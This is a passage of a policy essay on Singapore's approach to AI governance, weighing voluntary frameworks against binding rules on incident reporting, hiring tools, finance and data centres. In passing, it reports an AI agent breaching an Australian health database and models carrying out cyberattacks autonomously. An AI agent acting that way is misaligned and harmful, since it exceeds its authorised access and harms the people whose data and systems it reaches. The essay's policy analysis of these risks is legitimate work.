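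The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants, including researchers from American and Chinese institutions. It sorts the research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. It covers loss of control, so Singapore was hosting discussion of a risk that its guidance for companies did not address. The Consensus can steer funding and show rival countries where they gain from sharing results, but it does not oblige laboratories to do the research or to wait for it.

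The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) spread Singapore's approach more directly when it issued a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. The guide adopts the Model Framework's four areas of advice, from internal governance to communication with stakeholders, and a 2025 supplement on generative AI follows Singapore's nine dimensions. For a government with few AI specialists, a ready-made text is better than none. But the guide also repeats the gaps in Singapore's approach, and a country with weaker sector regulators than Singapore's is less able to respond when a company ignores the advice.

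In autumn 2026 Singapore went beyond asking for research and joined the EU and 19 other countries in calling for stronger safeguards on frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports Balakrishnan's view that it was too late for a pause but that new institutions could set safeguards and standards. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

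Balakrishnan cited the climate treaties as a model. They are an awkward precedent for a fast-moving technology, because countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the first protocol with binding emissions targets did not take effect until 2005. An AI convention would also do little about frontier models unless the United States and China joined.

### Cyber risk and access to models

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. On 5 May MDDI told Parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and could not test it, and that it knew of no local bank with access. It relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies.

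The ministry saw Mythos as part of a continuum. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and was more widely available, and open-source models were likely to catch up within months. Flaws that had taken expert teams weeks to find now took hours or minutes, so attackers could strike before organisations had patched their systems. MDDI called this an amplification of an existing risk and told organisations to get the basics right by updating their risk assessments, knowing which systems they have, patching faster, controlling their own use of AI, and using AI in defence. CSA wrote to the boards of all critical infrastructure owners the same day, and it can enforce directions to them under the Cybersecurity Act. That power applies to the possible victims of an attack, and MDDI mentioned no comparable power over the model's developer in its reply.

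MDDI also said in May that it had not yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from start to finish, though it expected this in time. In August an MP asked about reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks autonomously. MDDI answered that it had already addressed the matter in its May reply. The advice on patching was still sound, but the assessment behind it needed to be reviewed after July.

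The partnership with Microsoft was partly an attempt to solve the access problem. IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum on 12 June that covers joint research, information sharing and a policy framework for "trusted access to frontier AI models", in the words of TechNode Global. The research includes agents and ways to test the safety of models in different languages. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) links the agreement to concern about Mythos, but Mythos belongs to Anthropic, and the agreement cannot oblige Anthropic to provide access to it.

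The US government can also block access to models. By July another MP was asking about an American order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, that most users did not need frontier models, and that Singapore would work with several providers. This plan is reasonable for a business that needs a capable model, but it is less helpful to a safety institute, which cannot learn what one model can do by testing another.

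On 14 October IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, with more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. The taskforce is meant to defend the communications and media sector against attackers who use AI. AsiaOne reports that it will share intelligence on new attack techniques and publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. In July the central bank and the banks' association announced a similar taskforce of their own for finance (MAS and ABS, 2026). Better defences reduce the damage from a dangerous model no matter who built it, but neither taskforce supervises the companies that build such models.

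### What a small state can ask for

Singapore has a good argument for relying on research and standards. The leading developers train their models elsewhere, so a Singaporean limit on training would bind almost nobody. The EU can attach conditions to a market of some 450 million people, but a developer that disliked Singapore's terms would lose little by leaving a country of about 6 million. A good test is useful wherever people adopt it, and Singapore can bring American and Chinese researchers together. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, acknowledged the dependence on developers in AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), saying that "countries have to work with them."

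The argument is much weaker against a duty to report. Shanmugam said that he mainly wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to be transparent immediately when something goes wrong. He had in mind a recent case in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the Australian authorities only weeks later. When the MP Alex Yam asked whether developers had to notify Singapore promptly of such incidents, Tan did not point to any such duty, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). He said that Singapore welcomed companies taking responsibility, but could not simply wait for others to report that they were hacking it, and would keep its reporting rules under review.

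Singapore could impose a reporting duty without training or even testing a frontier model. Google and OpenAI have offices there, and Singapore's data protection law already requires organisations, including those based abroad, to report serious data breaches. A company might still conceal an incident, but it would risk a penalty, whereas it can turn down a minister's request without risking one.

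## The demand for binding rules, 2024 to 2026

The missing duty to report incidents is part of a wider objection. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) write that Singapore's approach relies largely on companies' voluntary participation and "does not itself create penalties or a general right of redress". The frameworks carry no penalties because they are soft law. Without a right of redress, someone harmed by an AI system cannot use the frameworks to demand compensation or a new decision, and must find another law that covers the case.

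Prabhakar and colleagues also see advantages in voluntary guidance, which can change faster than a statute and can be issued before anyone agrees on binding rules. But their comparison of eight jurisdictions shows a wide range of options between Singapore's approach and the EU's AI Act. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines for companies, but the government can request information and disclose noncompliance. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has some provisions for AI in specified high-stakes fields and others for very powerful models, which it defines partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU has revised the timetable for several of its rules on high-risk systems, which lends some support to Singapore's caution. A duty to answer a regulator's questions, as in Japan, would be much easier to introduce than such rules because it does not depend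 on agreed technical standards.

### Is a light touch neutral?

Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call Singapore's approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government influences companies without formal rules. They are mostly sympathetic. They think that AI laws are very hard to get right, starting with the definition of AI, and that soft law helps Singapore, as a small importer of technology, avoid clashing with the different regimes of the United States, the EU and China. They also note that Singapore's government can legislate quickly. But they ask whether voluntary compliance will protect people well enough as AI spreads, and they suggest stronger accountability measures without specifying any.

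Being able to legislate quickly justifies waiting only if the government would soon find out that something had gone wrong. It would hear about a deepfake of a minister within hours, but it might never hear about a lending model that wrongly turns away one applicant in fifty.

Later in 2025, *Issues in Science and Technology* printed a sharper letter, *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, in response to Harjani's article in the magazine. The writer signed as director of the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University and was presumably Jason Grant Allen, the lead author of *Governing intelligence*, who held that post in January. The writer calls the light touch "a political and economic settlement" that makes it easier for capital and technology to flow through Singapore, and rejects the idea that innovation needs protection from government, because public money built much of the AI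 industry through American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy. The writer concludes that Singapore may need to reconsider how much freedom it gives technology firms and that "hardening" the rules sector by sector might be appropriate.

The history is right, but it does not show that regulation is cheap, because governments helped chipmakers by spending money on them, whereas a testing requirement costs companies money. The history does weaken the presumption that only people who want rules have to justify their position.

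### Yeong's answer

Yeong had already given his answer in a *Straits Times* article of August 2024, where he sorted AI laws abroad into three types. The first type targets a particular use, as China and the EU do with the recommendation systems of online platforms. The second extends data protection law to AI that uses personal data. The third, such as the EU's AI Act, is a general law that regulates AI systems according to their risk.

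Singapore had decided against a general AI law "for now", preferring to apply existing laws to the harms that AI causes and to amend them where they fell short. Its misinformation laws cover both deepfakes and images altered by hand, and its Penal Code covers sextortion whether the intimate images are real or fake. Yeong added that sometimes the answer is not to use AI, and cited the Chief Justice's view that judging should remain largely human.

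He then described three kinds of government action:

- **Laws that support AI.** The Copyright Act lets developers train models on works to which they have lawful access. Amendments to the data protection law let companies reuse personal data for research and business improvement, though they must first try to develop the model with anonymised data.
- **Guidance on existing law.** The PDPC has explained how data protection law applies when companies build and deploy models. The Health Sciences Authority has set specific requirements for AI medical devices that manufacturers submit for registration.
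- **Capacity for testing and certification.** Yeong argued that effective regulation needs objective ways to measure whether a company meets a standard. He counted AI Verify, the central bank's Veritas toolkit and a course in AI ethics that had certified nearly 500 professionals as groundwork.

He ended by saying that Singapore was ready to introduce new laws if necessary.

Yeong was right that a country without an AI Act can still regulate AI. The medical device rules are a strong example, because the regulator reviews products before patients use them. But the statutory changes he listed under his three headings mostly gave companies permission to do things, while consumer protection came mostly through guidance. This evidence does not support his presentation of AI adoption and consumer protection as equal priorities.

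He also acknowledged that the approach assumes AI is "merely a tool". That assumption works well when a person is plainly responsible. In October 2026, according to AsiaOne, the senior minister of state Tan Kiat How cited an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang whose AI-generated script for sending emails exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. Data protection law applies to such a leak whether a person or an AI wrote the script. The assumption is less helpful when nobody intended the harm and the victim cannot see it.

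### A biased hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool to screen 500 men and 500 women who are equally well qualified, and it selects 200 of the men and 130 of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 65 per cent of the men's, well below the 80 per cent threshold that pymetrics used. At the men's rate, 70 more women would have got an interview. But the tool rejected 370 women, so about four in five of them would still have been rejected. None of them can tell whether she is one of the 70, because only someone with everyone's results can see the disparity.

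The Workplace Fairness Act, which Parliament passed in January 2025, forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race and age. In October 2025 MDDI listed it among the laws that cover many AI risks. In July 2026 the ministry told Parliament that employers who use AI tools must still meet the Act's requirements for fair and merit-based employment. But it also called the Act "upcoming", which meant that workers did not yet have its protection.

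Even when the Act applies, the case may be hard to prove. The tool may not have been given the applicants' sex. It may instead have scored people lower for gaps in employment, which are more common among women, and someone would have to decide whether that amounts to rejecting an applicant because she is a woman.

The Act addresses the employer's decision. MDDI did not name any law that requires the employer to test the tool beforehand, record selection rates by sex, or tell applicants that software screened them. Data protection law governs applicants' personal data, but the PDPC's guidelines on how open a company should be about its AI systems are advisory. A right to complain of discrimination is much less useful to someone who does not know that a tool was involved and cannot get the selection rates. Requiring employers to keep those rates and show them to an investigator would fill much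 of this gap, and the government would not have to choose a measure of fairness in advance.

People who apply for a loan are somewhat better placed. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, issued guidelines on AI risk that cover all financial institutions and take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Banks and insurers will also have to answer for AI that other companies supply, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. These are still guidelines, but MAS supervises the firms and can ask what they have done to follow them. This is close to the sector-by-sector approach that Yeong wanted, but most employers have no supervisor who routinely examines their software.

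### When would guidance become law?

From October 2025, MPs from the governing and opposition parties repeatedly asked what would lead the government to introduce binding rules. By November 2026, no minister had named a threshold, date or event that would trigger them.

In October 2025, Andre Low asked what the government's specific plan was for regulating agentic AI and whether it included new legal powers. MDDI listed existing laws, said it was reviewing its frameworks, and described government trials of agents. It did not commit to legislation on agents.

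In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou asked how MDDI would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework. He also asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok. MDDI replied that testing standards were still developing and that it would update its policies as they matured. It did not describe any audits, or point out that a voluntary framework gives an auditor nothing to enforce. This was the closest any of the replies came to stating a condition for introducing binding rules, and Singapore has since helped the standards mature by proposing one and accrediting testers. But MDDI did not say how mature the standards had to be, or whether the updated policies would be binding.

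On 6 May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agentic AI framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI replied that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and that it would monitor them with sector regulators and adjust the framework as necessary. Lim also asked how the ministry would ensure human accountability without compulsory disclosure. MDDI cited the framework's advice to tell users when they are dealing with an agent and to have a person review high-stakes or irreversible actions.

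The next day the ministry answered Cai's question about liability for serious harm that occurs even though a company took reasonable precautions. MDDI said that courts could apply tort and contract law. Neither clearly covers such a case, because negligence generally requires the victim to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a bystander has no contract with it. Yeong had mentioned product liability in 2020 as a possible route, but Allen and colleagues write that Singapore has no product liability laws. Cai had raised strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. The ministry shared the concern and said it would study whether there were gaps that needed legal measures, which was more open than most of its replies. One alternative is no-fault insurance, which the 2024 generative AI framework mentions as a way to compensate victims.

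In July Alex Yeo quoted the government's promise in its AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective", and asked what the thresholds were. MDDI offered three factors: how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures address that harm. The factors are sensible, but a company cannot use them to predict when a law will come. The ministry gave a more informative example, Singapore's law against digitally manipulated content of candidates during elections, where the harm was specific and the government could design a narrow response. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those on employment, but the ministry did not answer that question.

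In August Cai asked about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses, and MDDI referred him to the July reply. The government's language became slightly stronger in October, after an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database became public. Josephine Teo told Parliament the government was studying more safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). A day later Tan Kiat How said the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" its frameworks, as Elysia Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. MDDI had used the same words in its reply to Low a year earlier.

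In November Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry where people could verify an AI agent's identity and what it may do. Jasmin Lau, speaking for the ministry, supported the aim and said the government would assess whether it might eventually need one, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). The government's technology agency is already building an internal registry that links public agencies' agents to the officers responsible for them. A national registry would make enforcement easier, since a regulator has to identify an agent before it can penalise the owner, but someone would still have to decide what agents must not do.

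A government has some reason to avoid fixed triggers, because companies can stay just below a threshold and a number that suits one year may be useless the next. Ministers could still say what evidence they would consider, such as complaints, test results or reported incidents, without promising to act at a particular figure.

### How many companies follow the guidance?

No one can judge whether existing measures work without knowing how many companies follow them. PDPC's published cases do not show what share of companies use the Model Framework. Since nobody collects the self-assessments, the government would need a survey or inspections to find out. MDDI told Yeo that sector guidelines give agencies useful feedback for future policy. That is plausible, but the feedback probably comes mostly from companies that take the guidelines seriously.

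A newer voluntary scheme has the same problem. In July 2026 Teo launched guidelines that encourage chatbot providers to publish an information card, which she compared to a medicine label. The card explains in plain language what the chatbot can and cannot do, how its provider handles safety and personal data, and how to report a concern. Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) lists Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe among the organisations that intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next year. A company could do that without publishing a card.

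Making the card compulsory would be fairly easy, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. In September Cassandra Lee asked whether the government was considering compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare or children. MDDI repeated the factors from July.

Teo's comparison with aviation, made that same month, supports going further. She wrote that people board planes with confidence because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", and that civil aviation would never have grown without such assurances. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) quotes her as saying, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI." Yeong had argued in 2020 that early regulation would discourage companies from trying new uses of AI. Teo's example shows how rules can help an industry grow, though she also said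 that AI safeguards needed more research and testing. The measures she listed for now, including AI Verify and the model frameworks, are voluntary, unlike the safety checks that airlines must pass to fly.

### The data centre precedent

Singapore has already moved from guidance to licences in another part of the digital economy. In October 2023 a cooling fault at an Equinix data centre disrupted banking services at DBS and Citibank. IMDA issued advisory guidelines for cloud providers and data centres in February 2025, and on 7 October 2026 Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill.

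According to Lee Li Ying (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, the new law requires a licence for data centres that need at least 10 megawatts for essential computing equipment, and for cloud providers with average annual revenue of at least S$100 million from users in Singapore. Licensees must protect their services, plan for disruptions and notify IMDA of certain incidents. IMDA can fine them up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore. Every MP supported the Bill, though some worried that the requirements would drive investment to rival countries, a worry people also have about AI rules. Tan argued that a clear legal framework gives businesses certainty.

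AI is only partly comparable to data centres. Megawatts and revenue are easy to measure, but nobody has an equally good measure of an AI system's danger. South Korea's computing threshold identifies very large models but would miss a small one that screens job applicants. Singapore has about 70 data centres, while any business can deploy AI. An outage is also obvious within minutes, whereas women rejected by a hiring tool may never learn why.

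The precedent weakens the argument that binding rules must wait until standards mature. Parliament passed the Bill before officials had set the energy efficiency requirements or finished working out the details that they will put in later regulations and codes of practice. Those details will be easier to settle than the details of AI rules, because engineers knew much more about running a reliable data centre than anyone knows about testing an AI agent. But a duty to keep records or report incidents needs far less technical agreement than setting a pass mark for tests. Parliament could impose such duties for a short list of uses, such as hiring and lending, and leave the test methods for later.
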